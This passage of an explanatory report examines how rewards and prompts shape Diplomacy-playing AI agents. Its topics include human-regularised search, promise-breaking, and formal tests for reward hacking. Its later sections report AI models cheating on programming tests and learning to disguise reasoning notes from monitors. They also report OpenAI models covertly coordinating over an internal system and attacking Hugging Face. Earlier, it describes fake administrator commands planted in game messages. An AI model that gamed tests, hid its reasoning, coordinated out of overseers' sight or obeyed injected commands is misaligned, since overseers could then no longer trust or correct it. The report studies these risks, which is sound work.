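At $\lambda=0.1$, an agent that always betrayed would incur a penalty of $0.1\ln(1/0.2)\approx 0.16$ and score only 0.08 more than people do on average. At $\lambda=0.02$, the penalty is about 0.03, well below the 0.08 gain.

### What the penalty imports

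The anchor imitates whatever people did, including their betrayals. An agent with this penalty betrays at least as often as people whenever betrayal is worth more, and at $\lambda=0.1$ it still betrays 8% of the time when betrayal is a mistake. Keeping the rate down to 5% when betrayal is worth 0.1 more would require an anchor learned from people who betray only about 2% of the time. If the anchor also imitates messages, it will learn people's lies along with their greetings and proposals.

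An average can also hide differences between people. A 20% betrayal rate in some position could mean that one player in five always betrays there, or that every player does so one time in five. An anchor that takes only the board and recent orders as input can't distinguish these cases. In the first case, an ally could rely completely on four players in five, but an agent that matches the average would betray any ally 20% of the time.

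A designer could instead train the anchor only on players who kept their agreements. This would lower the rate of betrayal directly, but it would leave fewer games to learn from. It would also make the anchor worse at predicting the people the agent will meet, some of whom betray.

The paper proves that the divergence from the anchor is at most roughly the largest possible reward divided by $\lambda$. If scores run from 0 to 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the limit is 10 nats. This is a weak guarantee, since an agent could stay within this limit and still always choose an order that people choose only once in 22,000 times.

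The researchers tested how well the search predicted people's orders in 226 no-press games. With $\lambda=0.1$, it predicted them about as well as the imitation network did, and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of that network. With $\lambda=0.001$, it scored about 5% more than a search without the penalty and was about 6% better at predicting people. A small penalty can therefore make an agent stronger, presumably because the search applies it to every player and so predicts the others better.

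### Diplodocus

In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues used the penalty throughout self-play to train an agent called Diplodocus. The search draws a new $\lambda$ for each player from a range of values, which allows for opponents who play like typical people and for others who mostly maximise their score. The anchor stays the same throughout training. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) also keeps its anchor fixed, so that the final policy can't drift away from human conventions.

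When Diplodocus chooses orders in a real game, it models each player with a $\lambda$ between 0.0001 and 0.1, but after the first turn it uses 0.0001 for its own orders. By the formula above, a 0.001 advantage in value then multiplies an action's odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so the agent nearly always picks the best-scoring of the orders it considers. Human play affects which orders it considers and how it predicts other players' orders, but has little effect on its final choice. For the penalty to make Diplodocus as loyal as an average person, $\lambda$ would need to be much larger at this last step.

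The researchers tested four agents in a 200-game no-press tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people. The people knew that one player was a program, but not which one. The organisers paid them by the hour instead of by results, to discourage collusion. They also ended games at random, with a 20% chance each year from 1909 to 1912 and 40% from 1913, so players couldn't plan a betrayal for a known last turn. (A contractor mistakenly ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.)

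Two of the agents were versions of Diplodocus trained with different ranges of $\lambda$. The third, BRBot, was trained to beat six players that imitate people, with no penalty on its own play. The fourth was DORA. The table also shows their scores in a separate test against a mixed group of programs.

| Agent | Score among programs | Score among people | Rank by Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 28% | 27% | 1 |
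| Diplodocus-Low | 29% | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 18% | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 13% | 32 |

The ranks cover the 43 participants who played at least five games. The scores among people have standard errors of 3 to 4 points, so the tournament doesn't establish that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or even than BRBot, as the researchers acknowledge. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

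Three expert players then reviewed games from the tournament without knowing which agent was which. One criticised DORA, playing France, for attacking Italy, its only ally, and for not allowing for how vindictive people can be. BRBot made friendly moves towards everybody at once, which is of little use, and sometimes supported other players into its own centres.

All three experts chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with, but they disagreed on which version. Two considered Diplodocus-Low exceptional or very strong, while the third called it very weak. One expert observed that Diplodocus-Low seemed to reassess its alliances every turn, so it sometimes abandoned an ally before their cooperation had brought any benefit. One would expect this from an agent that searches afresh each turn with almost no penalty on its own choice.

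Diplodocus also did more than copy people. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, recalls that Diplodocus repeatedly found strategies that experienced players would usually avoid. For example, it played Germany, traditionally a land power, mainly with fleets in the early game.

### Cicero and DipLLM

Cicero combines the same kind of search with a language model of 2.7 billion parameters trained on human games. Meta's 2022 *Science* paper describes a cycle that goes roughly as follows:

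1. From the board and the conversations so far, Cicero predicts what each player will do.
2. A search with a penalty for departing from human play picks orders for Cicero, and orders that it can reasonably hope for from the player it is talking to.
3. The language model writes candidate messages that fit these plans.
4. Filters remove messages that make no sense, contradict the plans or would probably damage Cicero's position.

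New messages change the predictions, so the cycle repeats throughout the negotiations. Only the search is designed to achieve a high score. The language model learned to write as people do, and the filters enforce other requirements chosen by the designers. The last of these requirements can rule out truthful messages. For example, if Cicero plans to attack England, a message telling England so would fit the plan, but a filter should remove it because it would help England defend itself.

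Generating Cicero's training games this way took up to 448 graphics processors, according to *DipLLM*. The paper estimates that its own agent, which plays without messages, used only 1.5% as much data. The agent, also called DipLLM, chooses orders for one unit at a time. Each prompt describes the board and lists the orders already chosen for the player's other units, so the model picks from about 26 options at each step instead of an enormous number of combinations.

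DipLLM's training data came from games played by DipNet, which had learned by imitating people, so any human habits in the data came through DipNet. The researchers ran the penalised search on these games, with DipNet as the anchor, to estimate the value of each action. They then trained the language model to give more probability to orders with higher values.

Against a group of other programs, DipLLM averaged 23.0% and Cicero averaged 20.8%. Neither program used search or messages in these games, so the result doesn't show that DipLLM is better than Cicero at full Diplomacy. DipLLM still won more than an even share of games against six copies of Cicero with search switched on.

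The language model needed both training and the unit-by-unit method to score well. Against six copies of DipNet, the untrained model scored 0.2% when it chose all its orders at once and 9.9% when it chose them unit by unit. Training raised the score to only 0.8% with all orders chosen at once, but to 29.4% with the unit-by-unit method.

### Objectives in words

A designer can also write the objective into a language model's prompt, for example "You are France. Try to control 18 supply centres". Unlike training on a reward, prompting does not change the network, so its effect depends on what the model has already learned about such words. If the model misunderstands its instructions and loses a centre, it may make the same mistake in the next game.

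An instruction takes effect immediately and can express aims that are hard to turn into a number, such as "be a dependable ally unless somebody attacks you". But the model may still give weight to aims that the prompt rules out, as GPT-4 did in *Welfare Diplomacy* when it treated keeping up with France as a concern.

Some agents make up for part of the missing training by keeping notes. Richelieu, a 2024 agent by Guan, Kong and colleagues, prompts a language model to reason about the other players' intentions, set itself intermediate goals and reflect on earlier games. It improves through self-play without retraining the model. *DipLLM* tested an agent built with these techniques and found it too weak to include in the main comparison. That test was run without messages, though, which makes social reasoning less useful, so the result may not hold for Richelieu itself.

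### How much the wording matters

*Democratizing Diplomacy* shows how strongly wording can affect aggression. With the original prompt, the 24-billion-parameter model Mistral-Small ordered its units to hold, or stay put, in 58.9% of cases. The researchers then tried three increasingly aggressive prompts:

- The first told the model to support its own attacks before those of its allies. Holds fell to 45.8%.
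- The second called nearly every hold a wasted turn and praised even failed attacks. Holds fell to 40.8%.
- The third claimed that holding never wins, and described the units as "conquistadors, not castle guards". Holds fell to 24.1%.

Another small model, Devstral-Small, won three out of ten games as France with the original prompt and nine out of ten with the third one. Ten games is a small sample, and the new prompts also included better examples of how to write orders, so the aggressive language probably explains only part of the improvement. The third prompt also contains a false statement, since holding is sometimes the right choice. A program trained on game results could learn this, but a model given only the prompt has to rely on its earlier training to recognize the exaggeration.

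Instructions also change how models communicate. For example, permission to lie made GPT-5 mini's announcements less truthful. *Democratizing Diplomacy* set up a position in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey which method to use to win them over. Lies and sincere apologies worked better than reasoning or appeals to empathy and fairness.

They also let Turkey put fake administrator commands in its messages. Mistral-Small, which played the other six powers, softened towards Turkey after 31% of these attempts, compared with 11% for lies. This weakness is peculiar to objectives written in words. A prompted model reads both its instructions and its rivals' messages as text, so it may mistake a message for an instruction, whereas a rival's message can't change the reward that a program was trained on.

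Prompts don't override all of a model's existing tendencies. Under the same instructions, Qwen3's messages became more hostile as the game went on, while those of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral-Small stayed fairly calm. The researchers also suspected that good relations with other players made OpenAI's o3 reluctant to attack its allies. o3 and Kimi K2 scored about the same when players could exchange messages, but without messages o3 scored 3.1 points higher, where an extra centre is worth one point. This fits the explanation, but o3 might instead have been better at tactics and worse at using conversations to its advantage.

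Instructions alone don't make a model dependable either. The researchers used GPT-4o to find promises in eight games per model and compare them with the next orders. The four models broke between 35% and 51% of their promises on average. They broke 60% to 78% of promises to attack somebody together or to support another unit, but only 10% to 30% of promises to stay neutral. The researchers suggest that models understand which promises would limit them most. A simpler explanation is that staying neutral requires little skill, while these models often wrote invalid support orders. Any failure to act counted as a broken promise, so some of these broken promises were probably failed attempts to help.

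### Making models negotiate like people

If instructions aren't enough, a designer can train a language model on human messages, which resembles using human orders as an anchor. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) sorted messages from people and models by eight tactics, such as discussing moves, sharing information, building rapport, apologising and reassuring. They found that models use a different mix of tactics from people, and that training the models on human messages makes their mix more like that of people.

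To see whether the human mix of tactics is worth copying, researchers used a language model to label messages from games between people on webDiplomacy. All eight tactics correlated with gaining supply centres over the year, most strongly discussing moves (0.24) and building rapport (0.20). Eventual winners also used more tactics than losers with the same number of centres.

These correlations don't show that the tactics cause success. People who write more use more of every tactic, and a player in a promising position has more to discuss and more neighbours willing to listen. The categories also don't distinguish sincere messages from insincere ones. A player who reassures England the turn before attacking it is counted as using reassurance, just as a loyal ally is. Training a model to match the human mix of tactics could therefore make it sound more trustworthy without making it keep more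 promises.

### Which models researchers have tested

Most evidence on prompted models in standard Diplomacy comes from models that newer ones have replaced. The benchmark in *Democratizing Diplomacy* ranks twelve models as of mid-2025, with o3 first, Kimi K2 second and Gemma 3 12B last. The paper also lists Claude Opus 4, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro among the models it used. In 2026, Mohammed and colleagues tested the newer gemma-4-31B, but in Welfare Diplomacy rather than the standard game.

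*Age of LLM* (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5, in a different strategy game that has two players, hidden information and negotiation. In 54 matches, the models proposed many peace agreements but accepted only one. Most matches turned into a race to launch a nuclear weapon. GPT-5.5 was undefeated, though it played only seven matches.

The prompt urged the models to pursue victory actively, and peace ended the game in a draw. The researchers attribute much of the pattern to the rules, under which both sides launch in secret and at the same time. The prompt's wording may also have contributed, since a model told to pursue victory has little reason to accept a draw. Repeating the matches with a prompt that treats a draw as a good result would show how much the wording mattered.

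## How a reward can diverge from the designer's intention

A prompt that urges a model to pursue victory can lead it to refuse draws that its designer would have welcomed. Rewards can also go wrong, in at least four ways:

- The score omits something the designer wants. Suppose a designer wants a Diplomacy agent that people enjoy playing with, but rewards it only for centres. The agent then has no reason to answer a friendly message that can't affect its territory.
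- The agent exploits a proxy, which is a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, recall a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track.
- Each agent has the right reward, but together they reach a bad result. Two self-driving cars may both choose the fastest road for their passengers and get stuck in the same traffic jam.
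- The agent carries a habit from the game into other settings. A model that learned to dodge questions in Werewolf might later dodge a customer's question about a faulty product.

A better reward function can fix the boat, but not the traffic jam, because neither car's reward is wrong.

### Control and cooperation

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, study games in which several people each hand their decisions to a machine. If a machine doesn't act as its own person wants, they call it a failure of control. If the machines don't work well together, it is a failure of cooperation. Either failure can come from differing preferences or from a lack of ability. Diplomacy can produce all four combinations:

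| | Preferences differ | Ability falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The designer wants loyalty, but the reward is for territory, so the agent attacks its ally | The agent means to support its ally but writes an invalid order |
| Cooperation | B and C don't combine against A, because each wants to be the one who wins | Germany and Italy agree to attack Tyrolia, but both order support and nobody moves |

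In their example, two cars each choose between the Autobahn, which is worth 6 to a car, and a beach road, which is worth 2. If both cars choose the same road, congestion lowers that value by 3 on the Autobahn or 2 on the beach road. If the passengers have exactly the same preferences as their cars, control is perfect. Each car still does better on the Autobahn whatever the other does. It gets 3 instead of 2 if the other car is there, and 6 instead of 0 if it isn't. Both therefore take the Autobahn and get 3 each, although they could average 4 by taking turns on the beach road.

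Suppose two agents get 9 each if they cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while an agent that defects alone gets 10 and leaves the other with 0. Each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both end up with 1. Sourbut and colleagues prove that even with perfect control, people can lose almost the entire difference between their best and worst possible payoffs at the only equilibrium.

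This measure averages everybody's payoffs. Under a constant-sum score, the average across all seven players is always one seventh, so the measure can't detect a failure of cooperation among them. It can detect a failure between two allies, or among all seven players in Welfare Diplomacy, where players end up with fewer points for every year they delay disarming.

### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues give a formal test for whether a proxy can mislead. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the average return of policy $\pi$ under one reward function and $J_2(\pi)$ its average return under another. The two reward functions are hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

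$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

A pair of reward functions is hackable if switching from one policy to another can increase the return under the first function and decrease it under the second. Suppose an owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, but rewards a robot only for the attic. The robot gets more reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse, so the pair is hackable. If the robot gets equal rewards for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the pair is unhackable. The robot may still leave the kitchen dirty, but it never gets more reward for a set of rooms that the owner considers worse.

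The definition covers a single agent, and everything else belongs to its environment. In a game with several players, the environment therefore includes the other players' policies. If $T$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$ when everybody's actions are known, the probabilities that player $i$ faces are

$$T_{\pi_{-i}}(s'\mid s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\;T(s'\mid s,a_i,a_{-i}).$$

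A change in the opponents' policies $\pi_{-i}$ changes the environment, so it can change whether a pair of rewards is hackable even if both rewards stay the same.

Suppose a designer wants an agent that keeps its agreements but uses territory as the proxy. The agent can be loyal or betray its allies, and it makes 20 agreements per game. (The figures here and in the rest of this example are invented.)

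| Policy | Agreements kept | Centres if opponents punish betrayal | Centres if they never punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Betrays | 15 | 6 | 14 |

Loyalty is better by both measures when opponents punish betrayal, so the designer can safely reward territory. If opponents never punish it, betrayal earns four more centres than loyalty but breaks five agreements, so the pair of measures is hackable. If opponents punish with probability $q$, betrayal earns $14-8q$ centres on average, which is more than loyalty's 10 whenever $q$ is below one half.

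Training can move $q$ across that threshold. Kramár and colleagues found that sanctions can make honesty more rewarding, but honest agents get no practice at punishing and may stop doing it. A designer who tested the reward early in training, when $q$ was 0.8, would have found no conflict. If $q$ later fell to 0.3, the same reward would favour betrayal by 11.6 centres to 10.

The answer also depends on which policies the agent can learn. Suppose it could stay loyal until late in the game and then break one agreement, finishing with 12 centres even against opponents who punish betrayal. A reward for territory would then favour this policy over loyalty, although the agent would keep only 19 agreements.

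### Why almost every proxy fails the test

Two rewards that rank a set of policies in the same order can still disagree once the agent may choose between those policies at random. For example, a timid policy might keep 19 agreements and earn 8 centres against opponents who punish betrayal. Both rewards would still rank the loyal policy first, the timid one second and betrayal last. But an agent that decides at the start of each game whether to be loyal, with a 60% chance, or to betray averages 8.4 centres and 18 kept agreements. It does better than the timid policy on centres but worse on agreements.

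Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can use any policy, including randomised ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them treats all policies as equal. The same result holds if the agent can use only policies that score close to the maximum. But if the agent is limited to a finite set of policies, every reward has some useful unhackable proxy.

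The test is therefore very strict, as the researchers acknowledge. It counts any disagreement, however small, even one that a learning program would be unlikely to find. In earlier experiments they describe, the proxy and the true reward rose together at first, then the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising, so a proxy's early success is weak evidence that it will remain safe.

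*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking that compares the agent with a base policy, such as typical human play. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and it is hackable if the best policy for the proxy does worse than the base policy on the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than Skalse and colleagues'. Under this definition, an agent that maximises territory by keeping 15 agreements out of 20 is hacking the reward if typical players keep 17, but not if they keep 14.

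The correlation between territory and loyalty also depends on the opponents. In games where most players punish betrayal, those who keep their agreements tend to hold more centres, so territory looks like a good proxy for loyalty. But the proxy could fail if a designer who relied on those games then trained an agent against opponents who never punish betrayal.

Learning a reward from experts doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) consider a person who compares short clips and prefers those that end in promising positions. The usual learning method assumes that the person likes what happens in the clip itself, so in the simplest case the learned reward for a state equals its long-term value plus a constant. In Diplomacy, such a reward could encourage an agent to stall just short of victory, as a yearly reward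 for centres can. Marklund and colleagues expect the most trouble where large rewards are rare and an agent can easily remain in a promising but unrewarding position. Diplomacy fits fairly well, since victory comes at most once per game and a strong player can sometimes hold its position for years.

### An argument about carry-over

A designer might not mind an agent that betrays its allies in Diplomacy, where the rules allow it. The greater worry is that it will treat people the same way outside the game. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

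1. Training strengthens behaviour that raises the reward.
2. In these games, betrayal and domination raise the reward.
3. Dispositions that an agent learns in a game carry over to other settings.
4. So the trained system will deceive people or seek power elsewhere.

### Does training strengthen what raises the reward?

The clearest evidence comes from outside strategy games. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how OpenAI trained models to have a "nerdy" personality. The program that scored the models' answers happened to rate them higher if they mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so the models learned to mention them. OpenAI then used some of those answers to train other models, which also learned to mention these creatures.

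Rogero also reports a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, of cases in which human instructions conflicted with what a grading program would reward. OpenAI's model o3 favoured what the grader would reward, increasingly so as training went on.

Training can strengthen only behavior that the agent tries and the learning algorithm links to the reward. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded language models only for winning, results varied by game. In Secret Hitler, where elections and policies leave clear evidence about hidden teams, the models won about 63% of games by the end of training. In One Night Werewolf, they did about as well at the end of training as at the start.

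He, Li and colleagues (2026) had more success with the same kind of reward in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on three hidden-role games, including Werewolf. Its win rate against the larger Gemma-3-27B rose from 57% to 81%. The model had first learned to imitate winning players. The training program also replayed each starting position eight times and compared the results, which makes it easier to tell good play from a lucky deal. Either difference might explain the better results.

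The premise therefore accurately describes what training tends to do, but an agent won't necessarily discover a profitable betrayal.

### Do betrayal and domination pay?

Standard Diplomacy rewards domination because a player needs 18 supply centres to win. Betrayal helps against some opponents but not others. For example, Kramár and colleagues' agents that broke contracts lost their large advantage once their neighbours punished breaches.

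MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Pan, Chan and colleagues published in 2023, was an early attempt to measure unethical behaviour in game-playing agents. An agent plays text adventures by choosing between written options, and labels on the scenes record deception, harm to others and the pursuit of power. The researchers found some tension between scoring points and behaving ethically, but they could also steer agents to do less harm while still playing competently. The adventures have a single player, so an agent never faces other learning agents that might retaliate. The benchmark measures conduct only inside the games, so it can help show whether bad behaviour raises an agent's score there, but not whether the agent would also behave badly outside them.

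He and colleagues show in more detail what a reward for winning teaches. In their games, one side has to hide its identity from a majority. The table shows how Qwen3-4B changed during training, over three games it trained on and three it didn't. Qwen3.8-27B is an opponent Qwen3-4B never met in training.

| Measure | Before reward training | After 180 updates | After 240 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
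| Hidden side's speeches that frame a player it knows is innocent | 22% | 34% | 40% |
| Hidden side's speeches that state a known falsehood | 13% | 8% | 7% |
| Hidden side's wins against Gemma-3-27B | 51.9% | 74.4% | 63.9% |
| Hidden side's wins against Qwen3.8-27B | 37.5% | 37.5% | 35.6% |
| Majority's wins against Qwen3.8-27B | 40.8% | 57.2% | 54.2% |

(The row on falsehoods leaves out one game, Undercover, in which hidden players routinely copy the majority's description of a secret word.)

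The hidden side told fewer outright lies and made more false accusations, which are harder to disprove. This worked against Gemma, the opponent it had trained with, but not against the new opponent, so it had probably learned to fool Gemma in particular. Under the same reward, the majority learned to share information and coordinate its votes. In Werewolf, for example, the player who can inspect others announced the results in 63% of speeches, up from 35%. The majority's gains held against the new opponent.

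The second premise is therefore true of particular combinations of role, score and opponents, and false of others.

### Do habits from games carry over?

He and colleagues also tested their model outside the games, on 290 conversations from AI-LieDar, a test in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news. In one case, it is selling a product with a faulty zip. The untrained model assured the customer that there were no known issues. The table shows how the answers changed:

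| Training so far | Truthful | Conceals or is vague | States a falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| Imitating winning players | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| Imitation, then 180 updates on wins | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| Imitation, then 240 updates on wins | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

In both settings, the model told fewer outright lies and turned to deception that is harder to disprove, such as accusing innocent players in the games and concealing facts or being vague with customers. But the reward training didn't make it deceive more often overall. The drop in truthful answers, from 26.2% to 23.9%, is well within the range of chance.

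This is the most direct evidence on the third premise, but it is limited. Another language model played the customer and judged the answers. Qwen3-4B is small and was trained on honest and deceptive roles together. Training one copy only as the majority and another only as the hidden side would show whether practice at deception causes the shift.

The model's skills carried over only to similar games. Its overall rating rose in a tournament of 17 games, but the gains came from hidden-role games, and its performance in bluffing and broader social strategy games did not change significantly. But in a repeat of the main training run, the model's win rate in hidden-role games it hadn't trained on ended slightly below where it started.

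### Evidence from cheating on code

The strongest evidence that learning to cheat on one kind of task leads to other bad behaviour comes from programming. According to Rogero's summary of a November 2025 Anthropic study, models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

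In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the main effect with Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, along with hints about how to cheat, such as by making its program exit before the tests ran. They then tested the model in unrelated situations. In one, it works as a trading assistant and can gain a larger role by falsely accusing a human colleague of breaking the law. Overall misalignment scores rose in training runs where the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never did.

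Changing the instructions, a method called inoculation prompting, largely prevented the spread. When the prompt said during training that cheating was acceptable, the model still learned to cheat but scored about as well elsewhere as models that hadn't. However, Jose and Stastny cite another replication that found no measurable benefit.

This matters for Diplomacy because its rules explicitly permit lying. If cheating spreads because a model associates it with bad behaviour in general, a model that treats lying in Diplomacy as legitimate might not go on to lie outside the game. None of these studies tests this.

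Before the programming tasks, Jose and Stastny also trained some models on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as compatible with good behaviour. These models then expressed this view, even when challenged. But after learning to cheat, they had higher misalignment scores (0.37 to 0.55 per run) than models trained without the documents (0.25 to 0.36). A game-playing agent could likewise explain that lying is acceptable only in the game and still lie outside it.

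### Reward hacking in current models

This evidence is too weak to support the argument's conclusion that a trained system will deceive or seek power elsewhere. Betrayal doesn't always help an agent in the games, and the one direct test of whether behavior carries over found that deception changed in form but didn't increase. But the programming studies show that a narrow habit can spread widely, so a game agent's habits may also appear outside the game.

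Current models do cheat outside strategy games, whatever the cause. Rogero collects recent examples, all from programming and other technical tasks:

- METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at tasks in an early version of one programming test.
- Cursor, a software company, had another model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a standard programming test. The reviewer judged that 63% of the successful solutions had retrieved a known answer instead of working it out.
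- In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the AI repository Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on tests they had been set.

The Hugging Face attack also involved cooperation. OpenAI's models had used an internal software system for more than two months to pass messages and coordinate, and later gained control of it. OpenAI discovered this only when the system crashed. The company closed the loopholes and continued training, but the models found a new way to communicate within days.

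It isn't clear that more capable models cheat more often. Cursor found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models. On another benchmark, they also generally cheated more, except for Anthropic's Claude models, and on a third they cheated less. Rogero is more confident that the methods of cheating have become more sophisticated.

Telling a model not to cheat may have little effect. In a 2025 METR test, the cheating rate was 80% both with the original prompt and with "Please do not cheat" added. The rate was 95% when the model was told to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended.

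Making tests harder to exploit reduces cheating, though developers can rarely close every loophole. They can also monitor the notes that many models write while reasoning, where plans to cheat often appear. But if training penalises a model for what the monitor finds, the model can learn to disguise its notes and continue cheating. Similarly, the agents in Gifting learned not to sign contracts when they were penalised for breaking them.

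## Checking a reward function

A designer should check a reward function with arithmetic before training an agent on it. Arithmetic takes much less compute than training and can reveal some loopholes early. Closing them after an agent has found them is slow.

### Keeping, refusing and breaking a deal

For a chosen position, the designer writes down what every player would earn under the training reward if two players make a deal and keep it, if one refuses it, and if one breaks it. Take DipNet's reward, half of it for territory and half for the final result. At 12-10-8-4, A and B could agree to divide D's four centres. If B refuses, nothing changes. If A breaks the deal, it takes two centres from B instead, and D survives. In each case the game then ends in a draw. (The arithmetic is illustrative.)

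| Player | Both keep the deal | B refuses | A breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| D | −2 | 2 | 2 |

A earns 8 whether or not it keeps the deal, so this reward gives it no reason to do so. B earns 7 if A keeps the deal, 3 if A breaks it, and 5 by refusing, so B should accept only if A is more likely than not to keep it.

The calculation stops after one deal, so it leaves out retaliation. It also covers only the positions that designers think to include, and they tend to pick the ones they already worry about. Drawing some positions at random from human games helps.

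### Solving a small version of the game

In a small enough game, a program can list every combination of actions and look for equilibria. The equilibria indicate what players would do if each anticipated the others, which a payoff table doesn't show.

Anthony and colleagues did this with Colonel Blotto, in which each player divides coins among several fields. Whoever puts the most coins on a field wins it, and whoever wins the most fields wins the game. With three players, ten coins each and three fields, each player has 66 possible actions, which makes 287,496 combinations. With five players and six coins each, each player has 28 actions, but there are about 17 million combinations, so a version with several players has to be very small.

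Iterated best response and fictitious play are two ways of looking for an equilibrium. In iterated best response, players keep switching to whatever does best against the others' latest policies. In fictitious play, they respond to the average of everything the others have done so far. When the two were compared on a game in which players divide coins among three fields, fictitious play moved steadily towards an equilibrium, while iterated best response made no progress. This is because any fixed division loses to one that puts an extra coin on two fields and takes two from the third. For example, 5-4-1 beats 4-3-3.

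Blotto is a poor model of alliances because a player can hardly aim an action at a particular opponent. A game like Gifting, where each chip goes to a specific player, is better for studying betrayal. The designer solves the game twice, once with the game score and once with the training reward, and looks for equilibria that appear in only one of the two. Lu and colleagues proved that a potential-based term that is zero at the end of the game can't add or remove equilibria, so such terms don't need this check.

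A loophole that depends on the full map, such as a defensive line nobody can break, won't appear in the small game. Also, an equilibrium is only an outcome players could settle on, and learning agents may never reach it.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

The usual way to test a reward function is to train an agent on it and watch the result. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out that this can make a good reward look bad, if the learning algorithm fails to maximise it, or a bad reward look good. For example, if people prefer A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks them A, C, B, the agent still goes to A. The mistake appears only when A is unavailable and the agent goes to C instead of B.

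They propose comparing two rewards directly, without training anything. Their measure, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first replaces each reward $R$ with

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are states and actions drawn at random. The added averages cancel any potential-based shaping, so two rewards that differ only by such shaping become identical. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two results over a sample of possible moves and reports $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. The distance is 0 for rewards that agree perfectly, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

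If a reward depends only on how the turn ends, the first step merely subtracts a constant, and the distance depends on an ordinary correlation. Here is an invented example:

| How the turn ends | Intended reward | Reward for territory |
|---|---|---|
| Gains a centre honestly | 1 | 1 |
| Gains a centre by betraying an ally | −1 | 1 |
| No change | 0 | 0 |
| Loses a centre | −1 | −1 |

If all four results are equally common in the sample, the correlation is 0.45 and the distance is 0.52. If betrayals make up 4% of the sample and the other results 32% each, the correlation rises to 0.89 and the distance falls to 0.24. Neither reward has changed, but an agent trained on territory would seek out betrayals, which the second sample mostly leaves out.

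Gleave and colleagues prove a bound on the damage. If an agent maximises one reward perfectly, its loss under the other is at most

$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\times\text{(EPIC distance)}.$$

$\lVert R\rVert_2$ measures the size of the reward, and $K$ is the largest ratio between how often a trained agent meets an event and how often that event appears in the sample. If the agent learns to betray somebody on half its turns, $K$ is at least 12.5 for the second sample. With $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is then several thousand points. This is valid but uninformative, because the returns of two policies can't differ by more than 200 points when rewards lie between −1 and 1.

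Computing EPIC exactly also requires every possible transition. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that this is feasible only in small environments. In Diplomacy, a designer would have to estimate EPIC from samples.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, take account of how the environment actually responds. One version of their method starts with

$$c(R)(s,a,s')=\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S')-V^{\pi}(s)+\gamma V^{\pi}(S')\big].$$

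For each of the two reward functions, the method first computes how much better an action turns out, on average, than following a reference policy $\pi$, such as choosing at random. It then scales the results to the same size and measures the distance between them. The distance is zero exactly when both reward functions rank all policies in the same order. A small distance guarantees a small worst-case loss, and a large one guarantees that some pair of policies produces a large loss.

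In 49,152 comparisons on small random environments, this measure had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual loss, against 0.78 for EPIC. Estimates from samples are less accurate. In a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.90 when it should have been 0, and the estimate for a reward and its exact opposite was 1.71. The order was right, so these estimates can be used to rank candidate rewards, but a single estimate isn't very informative on its own.

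### Why changing opponents limit these measures

From one player's point of view, the other players are part of how the environment responds. The invented agent described earlier could stay loyal, keeping 20 agreements and finishing with 10 centres, or betray its allies, keeping 15 agreements and finishing with $14-8q$ centres, where $q$ is the chance that opponents punish betrayal. In this example, the reference policy chooses each option with probability $1/2$.

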